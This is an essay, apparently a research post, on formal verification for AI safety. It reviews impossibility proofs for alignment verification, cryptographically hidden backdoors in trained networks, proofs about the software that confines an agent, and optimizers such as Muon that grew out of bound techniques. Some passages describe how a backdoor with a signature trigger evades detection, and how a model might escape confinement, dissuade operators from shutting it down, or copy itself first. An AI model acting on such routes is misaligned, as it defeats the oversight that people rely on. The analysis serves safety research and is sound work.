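Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The reply is that nobody needs to prove this much. Advocates have proposed DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which only requires the machine to compare each order with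 a list. This seems right, but the narrower proof also gives less protection. A new virus designed by an AI system wouldn't be on the list, and predicting its effects is the problem Dickson calls intractable.

Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Dickson notes that researchers at Google took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. A proof doesn't need exact data if it covers every state consistent with the measurements, as proofs about controllers do, but that set of states has to be small enough for the proof to succeed. The set can be small enough for the temperature of a boiler, but the range of states of mind a reader might be in is far too large for anyone to prove that a message won't mislead them.

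Another objection is that customers may not be using the machine that the proof describes. The maker could have altered a circuit, or an online chatbot could be running a different model. Advocates propose hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it, so that a valid digital signature shows the machine is intact. Customers would still have to trust the factory, but inspectors can visit it, so this objection is less serious than those about modelling.

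### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some papers go further than Dickson and argue that mathematics itself forbids a proof of alignment. Ayushi Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, considers procedures that examine a system and answer "aligned" or "unaligned". According to the main theorem, no procedure can have all three of these properties, though it can have any two:

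- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Generality: it certifies every aligned system, and its certificate covers every possible input.
- Tractability: its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

The computational part of the argument is sound. A procedure with the first two properties would solve the verification problem exactly, and exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. For a transformer with unlimited precision or unlimited room for reasoning, the problem is undecidable. Such a transformer can run any program, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Real models have finite precision and memory, so the problem is decidable for them but far too large to solve in practice.

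Agarwal's argument that a sound and fast procedure can't be general relies on networks that compute the same function in different ways. In the toy network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), swapping the two neurons changes the order of the internal activations but never the output. Agarwal assumes that one of the two versions, original or swapped, can be aligned and the other misaligned, so a procedure that gives both the same verdict must be wrong about one. But the theorem also assumes that alignment depends only on the function the network computes. These assumptions contradict each other, so no definition of alignment meets the theorem's conditions.

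The evidence offered for the first assumption is about something else. In one experiment, game-playing agents learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin had always been during training, rather than to find the coin. When someone moves the coin, such an agent behaves differently from one that learned to find it, so the two compute different functions.

The remaining part, that a general and fast procedure can't be sound, assumes that a fast procedure can cover only finitely many inputs. This is true of testing, but interval arithmetic uses the network's weights to bound its outputs for infinitely many inputs in one short calculation.

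Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast procedure can give the right answer for every network. Agarwal suggests restricting the inputs to get around this limit, but that isn't enough by itself, because verification stays NP-complete even when every input lies in a box. Restricted domains help in practice because a verifier may return "unknown", and because a developer needs a proof about only one network, which can be designed and trained to be verifiable. The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks succeeded on a restricted domain.

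*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five impossibility arguments. Yao assumes that a capable system can reproduce any yes-or-no function on a set of inputs, that safety means no catastrophe on any input, and that society tolerates less risk as systems become more powerful. To show that checking safety is hard, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system whose inputs are the possible assignments of values to those variables. The system acts safely on an input exactly when that assignment makes the formula true. It is therefore safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and deciding that is coNP-complete. Such a system may fail on just one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the result applies when the tolerated failure rate is below 2⁻ᵐ. With 30 variables, that is about one in a billion, the standard Yao expects society to demand.

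Yao anticipates the objection that hard cases may be rare in practice, and replies that a capable AI system will search for the situations where its safeguards fail. This reply confuses the worst-case input, which a hostile system may look for, with the worst-case network. The theorem concerns the network that is hardest to verify, and the developer chooses the network.

Another of the five arguments is that safe networks have "measure zero", meaning that randomly chosen weights would be safe with probability zero. Yao's proof is mistaken. Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any safe network unsafe, but this is true only of a network that meets the specification with no margin. For example, if a network computes z = wx, with one weight w and x between −1 and 1, and the specification requires z ≤ 3, then every weight from −3 to 3 is safe. In Yao's own experiment,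 a small but nonzero share of random linear systems met a safety threshold (186 of 50,000, or 0.372 percent). Training also doesn't choose weights at random.

Yao recommends, among other options, limiting the abilities of AI systems to a level where verification remains feasible. This is close to Agarwal's restricted domains, and developers can choose it for some tasks and still use powerful models for others.

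In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publicised a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt x that the policy forbids, that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits, with n equal to a million. A program could then search through all proofs until it found one of this kind, and print that x. The program has to contain a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes 20 bits. For a large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement whose proof it found.

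The theorem is valid, but the truth that the checker can't prove is about the length of programs, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that refuses every prompt is perfectly robust, and so is an assistant that accepts only a hundred approved questions. The filter is useless and the assistant is very limited, but usefulness isn't part of the theorem.

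Vassilev extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length. These systems have a finite number of possible prompts, so a table could in principle list the correct decision for each. In one of the two cases in Vassilev's proof, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, and the theorem holds only because a checker can't prove a false statement.

NIST recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and prepare to recover quickly from failures. This is good advice because attackers keep breaking real guardrails. A better theorem would have to show that any filter useful enough to deploy lets at least one harmful prompt through.

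*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies similar theorems to systems that modify themselves and to chains of AI supervisors. It also argues that the same limits apply to finite hardware, citing Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in all finite structures. But that theorem covers structures of every finite size, so it doesn't establish the limits for a particular computer, whose size is fixed. No algorithm can correctly judge every possible self-modification, but a system could refuse any change that comes without a proof. It would reject some harmless improvements, which seems acceptable.

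### Networks that someone else trained

Relying on developers to choose a network that is easy to verify fails if the developer is the adversary. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Their simplest construction adds a check for a digital signature to the network. The network behaves normally unless part of the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the trainer's secret key can produce. A customer who can only run the network would have to forge a signature to discover the backdoor.

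A customer with access to the weights might notice the components added for a backdoor. For one type of training that uses random numbers, however, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the backdoor in those numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, nobody can efficiently distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with the weights and the training data. The trainer can still change the label the network gives any input by altering the input slightly.

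As a result, a fast, sound verifier must return "unknown" for almost all networks of this type, including the honest ones, when asked to certify robustness at a radius that covers the trainer's alterations. Suppose it could certify half of the honest networks. It could never certify a backdoored one, because that certificate would be false. A "proved" result would therefore distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues showed to be infeasible.

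Yao uses a similar backdoor to argue that no technique for aligning a finished model can make every model verifiable. Despite both results, a customer can still demand a different type of network, such as one from certified training, with a proof the customer can check. The customer could also supply the random numbers and audit the training, or use the network only behind a verified checker. No one can supply the proof for a large language model from an untrusted source, so only the audit and the checker remain as options.

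### Proofs about the software around a model

Proving things about ordinary programs has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to be too expensive for almost everyone, as Smith notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The researchers include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs about neural networks.

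The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by fuzzing, which means running programs on large numbers of generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the researchers automatically turned the existing tests into specifications. Each specification requires that the library not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude then had to prove this in a language the proof checker Rocq can read. The proofs total about 180 million lines. A typical compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library.

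These proofs succeeded for inputs of 64 megabytes, which is over 500 million bits and far more than any image in the earlier sections. They probably succeeded because people deliberately structure programs in ways a proof can use. For example, a loop that reads a file usually checks that it hasn't passed the end, and a proof can use that check for files of every length. Either training doesn't leave such checks in a network's weights, or nobody knows how to find them in a large network.

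Language models are well suited to writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model's nonsense does no harm, because the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to writing the specification. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would help enough with models of the world before it was too late. Claude's proofs support the view that AI would help with proofs, but they don't test Dickson's doubt about models of the world.

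A proof of a program does not cover whatever the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the software on which the verified code ran. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* makes the related point that a software proof connects the program to its specification, but not the specification to the world.

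For AI safety, such proofs are most useful in the software that confines a model. Suppose an agent can act only through a program that blocks any attempt to write outside one folder. A proof about that program holds for every model, including a hostile one. But the program doesn't restrict what the agent writes inside the folder. The agent could leave a flaw in the code it was asked to write, and the proof would still hold even if an employee then copied that code to a bank's servers.

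Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises research into whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. This is easier to answer than whether they could secure the model's conduct. More secure infrastructure would protect a model's weights from theft and make it harder for the model to escape, without making the model more intelligent. However, developers who trust that infrastructure could give a model more freedom than its conduct justifies.

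### Which parts of alignment have a formal statement

Agarwal argues that alignment has no agreed mathematical definition, so a claim that a system is "99 percent aligned" has no clear meaning. Yao adds that people use machine learning precisely where they can't list all the rules. Both points count against proving alignment as a whole, but they don't rule out proving that a system follows particular rules that someone can list.

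Permissions are the easiest case. The rule "The agent never sends data to an address outside this list" refers to events that a computer records, and engineers can enforce it with a small program. Limits on spending, computing time and access to a model's own weights are similar.

Accepting shutdown is partly of this kind. Engineers can state, and perhaps prove, that the computer stops running the model within a second of receiving a signal. But a model might persuade the operator not to send the signal, or copy itself elsewhere first. One could require that the model's actions never make the signal less likely than if it had done nothing. This requirement can be stated precisely in a world model that includes the operator, but proving that the model meets it would require predicting how the operator responds to everything the model might write, so Dickson's objection applies again. The requirement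 may also be too strict, since a model that does its job well gives people fewer reasons to switch it off.

Honesty can be stated formally when a claim concerns something on record. For example, a checker could allow an agent to report that its tests passed only if the log contains a successful run on the final version of the code. The checker would need to read the log as well as the response. Most claims have no such record, and for those, honesty means that what a model says matches what it believes. Nobody has an accepted definition of belief in terms of weights and activations. If interpretability researchers found one, honesty would become a relation between a network's internal state and its output that a verifier could at least try to bound.

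## Bounds that became tools for training and using AI

A verifier doesn't change a network's weights, so it doesn't make the network more capable. But a bound can also describe training, such as how much the loss can rise when an optimizer (the program that updates the weights) takes a step. Researchers have built one optimizer on such bounds and used them to explain another, which companies now use to train language models with over a trillion parameters. This use counts as a capability externality of safety research only if the method came from safety research. The method may instead draw on older mathematics that safety and capabilities research share, or people may have only suggested the benefit.

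### A ceiling on the training loss

Each step of ordinary training computes the slope of the loss and moves the weights a short way downhill. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Engineers usually find it by trial and error, because the slope describes the loss only near the current weights. If the rate is too high, the loss can rise, and if it is too low, training takes far longer than necessary.

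An upper bound on the loss can remove the guesswork from choosing a training step. Suppose a curve touches the loss at the current weights and never falls below it nearby. The curve's lowest point in that region is no higher than the current loss, and the loss there is no higher than the curve, so moving to that point can't increase the loss. This method, majorization-minimization, is decades old, but people had to work out a suitable curve by hand for each problem. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (Streeter and Dillon, 2022) introduced AutoBound, a program that derives the curve from the formula for the loss.

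One of their examples is f(x) = exp(x²), starting at x = 0.2, with a bound that must hold for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Write d for x − 0.2. Then x² = 0.04 + 0.4d + d², which lies between 0 and 0.25. For v in that range, a known bound on the exponential is

exp(v) ≤ 1.0408 + 1.0408(v − 0.04) + 0.5588(v − 0.04)².

Substituting the expression for x² gives

f(x) ≤ 1.0408 + 0.4163d + 1.1302d² + 0.4471d³ + 0.5588d⁴.

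Interval arithmetic then removes the higher powers. Since d lies between −0.7 and 0.3, d³ is at most 0.3d² and d⁴ is at most 0.49d². Adding these to the d² term leaves a quadratic:

f(x) ≤ 1.0408 + 0.4163d + 1.538d².

The bound is lowest at d = −0.135, which moves x to 0.065. It guarantees a value of at most 1.0126 there, and the true value is 1.0042, down from 1.0408. Newton's method, which uses the exact curvature at the starting point, would have landed closer to the minimum at x = 0, but without a guarantee that the value would fall.

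AutoBound's memory use grows with the number of variables in the bound, so it can't bound the loss as a function of every weight in a large network. SafeRate, the optimizer that Streeter (2023), in *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms*, built on it, bounds the loss along a single line. An existing method such as Adam, a widely used optimizer, picks a direction v for the weights w. AutoBound then computes a polynomial P with

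loss(w + ηv) ≤ P(η)

for every learning rate η from 0 up to some maximum, and SafeRate uses the η that makes P smallest. A wider range of η loosens the bound, so the program adjusts the maximum as it goes. It doubles the maximum if the chosen η was at least half of it, and otherwise halves it.

### What SafeRate achieved

Streeter trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With one hidden layer, SafeRate using Adam's directions reached a lower training loss after 1,024 steps than any of the tuned optimizers it was compared with. But each step took about 2.5 times as long as one of Adam's, so Adam made slightly more progress per second. A version that sets a separate learning rate for each layer took about 13 times as long per step with one hidden layer and 100 times as long with two.

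The bounds were surprisingly tight. Along the first step, a fourth-degree polynomial stayed close to the true loss even for a network with 64 hidden layers. An older method, which uses interval arithmetic to bound the second derivative, gave a learning rate 11 times smaller than AutoBound's with three hidden layers and over 2,500 times smaller with four. AutoBound does better because it tracks, for as long as possible, how each intermediate quantity depends on the input. Linear expressions beat plain intervals in verification for much the same reason.

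The main obstacle to wider use is that every step in these experiments used all the training images. Developers train language models on a different small batch at each step, and a bound on the loss for one batch doesn't rule out a rise in the loss on the rest of the data. Streeter suggested extending the method to batches and computing the bound from a random subset of the data. That bound would be faster to compute but no longer guaranteed to hold.

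AutoBound drew partly on safety research. Streeter and Dillon report that they generalised interval bound propagation, which they cite as a method for training verifiably robust networks, to handle operations such as matrix products. Most of the rest comes from older work on interval arithmetic and on Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the error. A Taylor model's error interval has a fixed width, so the upper bound it gives can lie above the loss even at the current weights, and minimising that bound might not lower the loss. AutoBound multiplies the interval by a power of the distance from the current weights, so the error is zero at those weights.

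This work directly adopts a robustness technique, but it has improved capabilities very little so far. In 2023, Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues used a related optimizer, which also needs no learning rate, to train networks at a larger scale, on ImageNet. Streeter notes that they developed it independently and that it relies on approximations, so its curves are not true upper bounds.

### Limiting how far an update can change a layer

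Muon, the optimizer used to train the trillion-parameter models, can also be explained by a bound. If the weights of a linear layer change by ΔW, its output for an input x changes by ΔW x, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖ times the length of x, where ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm of ΔW. An optimizer can therefore limit the effect of a weight update by limiting the update's spectral norm, the same norm that Lipschitz certificates for image classifiers use to limit the effect of changing the input.

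Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, derive a bound on the loss for the simplest case, a single linear layer with squared error. Suppose the layer has d_in inputs and d_out outputs, and every input vector has length √d_in. Then

loss(W + ΔW) ≤ loss(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½ (d_in/d_out) ‖ΔW‖²,

where G is the gradient and ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first two terms are the straight-line prediction from the slope. Because squared error is exactly quadratic, the only thing missing from that prediction is the average of ‖ΔW x‖²/(2d_out), and ‖ΔW x‖² is at most ‖ΔW‖² d_in. Choosing the ΔW that makes the right-hand side smallest is called steepest descent under the spectral norm. It follows the same recipe as SafeRate, except that the bound also determines the direction of the update.

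To find the best update, one can split the gradient matrix into independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. Raising the weaker directions of an update to match the strongest therefore doesn't increase its spectral norm, so the update stays within the limit. The best update has equal strength in all of these directions.

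For example, suppose the gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others, and the spectral norm of the update may be at most 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by 0.01, and the straight-line prediction is that the loss falls by

10 × 0.1 + 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 1.99.

An update with strength 0.1 in every direction gives a predicted fall of

10 × 0.1 + 99 × 1 × 0.1 = 10.9,

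although the most it can change the layer's output is the same. *Mousse* (2026) makes the general point that a spectral limit allows much larger total updates than a limit on the overall size of the matrix, while still restricting the change in any single direction.

Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result by applying a polynomial to the matrix several times. A common choice, which *Muon* (2025) uses in a study of language-model training, has the following effect on each singular value s:

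s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Five rounds turn a singular value of 0.1 into about 0.71 and one of 0.34 into about 1.10. These results are close enough to 1 for training, but the rounds don't enforce a strict limit. The inequality for a linear layer motivates Muon, but it doesn't bound the loss of a deep network. Engineers still have to tune Muon's learning rate, and nothing guarantees that a step will lower the loss.

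### How much computation Muon saves

Before Muon, the usual optimizer for language models was AdamW, a variant of Adam. Without its running averages, Adam moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, whatever matrix the weight is in. Muon replaces AdamW for the weight matrices inside the network, while AdamW usually still updates the word embeddings and the output layer.

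The repository published with *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improves sample efficiency by over 30 percent and takes less than 3 percent more time. The 2025 study found a larger gain, with Muon needing only 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's computation to reach any given loss. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites a similar twofold gain for training from scratch and notes that Muon stores one running average per weight instead of two. In that paper's test of fine-tuning an image-and-text model on one processor, Muon took up to 1.2 times as long as Adam, which would offset only part of a twofold saving.

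Large developers soon adopted Muon. *MuonAll* (2025) describes Moonlight, a language model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, which its developers trained with Muon on 5.7 trillion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. According to *Convergence of Spectral Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2026), DeepSeek used Muon for most parts of its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. These models all come from Chinese companies that publish much about their training methods. Companies that keep their methods secret may use Muon too.

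Some researchers doubt that Muon is always better, or that the spectral norm explains its success. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons often also change other things, such as weight decay or the treatment of attention. In their more controlled tests, Muon did not consistently beat Adam. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) argues that updates with random singular values, or with their order inverted, work just as well. If so, the benefit can't come from equalising the singular values, and the bound is at best part of the explanation.

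Those results cast more doubt on the theory than on the optimizer. Companies that spend heavily on training runs have good reason to check that their optimizer works, and several have chosen Muon. Halving training computation is also a much larger gain in capability than any found so far in work on certificates, so it matters a great deal where the idea behind Muon came from.

### Whether Muon came from robustness research

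Muon's stated sources are almost entirely in optimization. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) traces descent under unusual norms to a 2014 method for maximum-flow problems, which involve finding how much can pass through a network of pipes or roads. In 2015 David Carlson and colleagues applied spectral descent to neural networks because the loss has a natural upper bound in the spectral norm. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) name Carlson's papers and a 2017 paper on a related form of gradient descent as the closest earlier work. They also show that Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, approximates the same update.

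Bernstein and Newhouse wanted rules that build an optimizer automatically from the structure of any network. They list Streeter and Dillon's work on AutoBound among several projects that inspired this aim, but the spectral norm did not come from that work.

The mathematics does overlap with robustness research. In 2017 Moustapha Cisse and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial images by repeatedly adjusting the singular values of the weights with

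s → (1 + β)s − βs³,

which pushes them towards 1. With β = ½, this is the simplest version of the iteration that Muon applies to its updates. But Bernstein and Newhouse trace the iteration to numerical papers from 1970 and 1971, long before anyone worried about adversarial images. The connection is therefore shared ancestry. Muon would probably exist even if nobody had ever tried to certify a classifier.

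### Transformers with an enforced Lipschitz limit

Optimization research has in turn contributed ideas to work on certificates. Three of Muon's developers helped write *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025), which uses the optimizer to limit how sensitive a transformer is to its input.

Muon makes this easier because the size of each update is known in advance. Many optimizers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the learning rate is η and the decay setting is λ, a step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds an update with spectral norm at most η (provided the polynomial never exceeds 1). The norm w stops growing when

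w = (1 − λη)w + η,

which gives w = 1/λ. Weight decay thus becomes a strict limit on the weights, which it isn't with AdamW. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* reaches the same conclusion by a different route. But with λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, and in a plain chain of 50 such layers the product of the limits is 10⁵⁰, far too large for a useful certificate.

Newhouse and colleagues therefore tried stricter limits. One of them, the spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value s with s − αs³ and then applies s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, this lowers a singular value of 1 by 2.7 percent and one of 0.1 by only 0.0003 percent, so it mainly affects the directions that are too strong. Across 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

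They also had to redesign the transformer. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input, so even a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can double the bound, and twelve of them can multiply it by 4,096. With N layers, the new design adds (N − 1)/N of the input to 1/N of the block's output, which keeps the bound at 1 as long as each block's own bound is 1. Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz bound, so they changed its scaling, removed the usual normalisation and limited the size of the activations that enter it.

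A small transformer trained on Shakespeare did well under these limits. With a bound below 2, it predicted 60 percent of held-out tokens correctly and had a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned. The results for a transformer with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, were much worse:

| Training | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
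|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Strictest limit | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Looser limit, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Loosest limit | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is sound but useless, because guaranteeing that the output moves by less than 1 would require the input to move by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, and the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The model with this bound also needed four times as much text to match the ordinary model's accuracy. A bound of 10 is small enough to be meaningful, but the model with that bound gets only slightly more than half as many tokens right as the ordinary one. Strict limits therefore lower capability, as certified training does for images.

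Without its usual normalisation layers, the redesigned transformer failed to train until Newhouse and colleagues applied the looser limits to its weights. The limits also kept its largest activation to 160, which fits easily in the common 16-bit half-precision format. The ordinary model's largest activation exceeded that format's maximum of 65,504. Formats with fewer bits make networks cheaper to train and run. However, the activations were measured on one batch of 393,000 tokens, and Newhouse and colleagues suggest low precision only as something to test.

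Others already limit weights to help training. Newhouse and colleagues note that MuonClip, an optimizer that Moonshot AI made for trillion-parameter training, directly restricts some attention weights to stop attention scores from growing too large. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) limits the spectral norms of both the weights and the updates, and reports a lower loss than Muon for models with 70 million to 1.8 billion parameters. *Modular Manifolds*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives similar reasons for keeping weights, activations and gradients within a healthy range. None of these methods needs a Lipschitz bound small enough to certify anything. Research on better ways to enforce weight limits could still help them, so of all the certificate work covered here, it seems most likely to lead to a future capability gain.

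### Planning, pruning and cheaper arithmetic

Bounds on a trained network can also make it more useful or reduce the computation needed to run it. For example, a robot might plan with a network that predicts the result of each action, looking for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted penalty. It can search with branch and bound, the method verifiers use to split a problem into cases. If one group of plans includes a plan with a penalty of 5, and a lower bound proves that every plan in another group has a penalty of at least 6, the program can discard the second group without evaluating any of its plans.

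Streeter and Dillon tested this kind of search on a toy problem with one variable. The search used AutoBound's bounds to find the minimum of 2(x − 1)² + (x − 1)³ between −2 and 2, to machine precision, in 17 steps. Real plans have many more variables, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with them. The result also depends on the accuracy of the network's predictions, just as a proof about a controller depends on the accuracy of its model of the system being controlled.

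Engineers can use the ranges that a verifier computes for each neuron to prune a network. If a neuron's range shows that its ReLU always outputs zero, an engineer can delete the neuron without changing the network's answer on any input the range covers. Deleting 300 such neurons from a layer of 1,000 removes 30 percent of the weights into and out of that layer. Where ReLUs always act as the identity, the engineer can sometimes merge the layers around them.

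The same ranges can prevent overflow. Suppose a chip multiplies 8-bit inputs, which lie between −128 and 127, by whole-number weights and adds up the results. If the absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to 250, the total cannot exceed 250 × 128 = 32,000. A signed 16-bit register holds numbers up to 32,767, so the chip doesn't need a larger and more expensive one.

Databases can use a learned index, a small network that predicts where a record lies in a sorted table. Its error is particularly easy to bound because the network can have a single input. In a table of a million records, ordinary binary search takes about 20 comparisons. If a verifier proves that the prediction is never wrong by more than 100 places, about 8 comparisons are enough. Without the proof, the program would need a slower backup search in case a record lay further away.

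These savings were calculated for simple cases, not measured, and they all depend on tight ranges. For a large language model, current methods could prove only ranges so wide, over all possible texts, that hardly any neuron would qualify for deletion. The uses that seem practical involve small networks with few inputs and would contribute little to general AI capability.

There is also little public sign that leading AI companies are working on verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list the organisations behind the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, and all were universities or public research bodies, apart from one developer with no affiliation. The list shows only that no leading AI company entered its own tool, since a company could use a verifier without competing.

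### Proof checkers as a source of rewards

Formal verification has improved AI capability far more directly in mathematics, but without any bound on a neural network. A language model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Training rewards the model for accepted proofs, which makes similar attempts more likely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and in 2024 the system solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

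People don't have to grade the attempts, so a model can train on millions of problems. As with proofs about software, the main weakness is the statement to be proved. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, the model may be rewarded for proving something easier.

The checker examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't show what the network will write next or how it will behave on another task. Using it applies formal methods directly to making AI more capable, but doesn't depend on any proofs about a network's weights. It therefore counts against the idea that publishing formal verification work is harmless in general, but not against research on network bounds.
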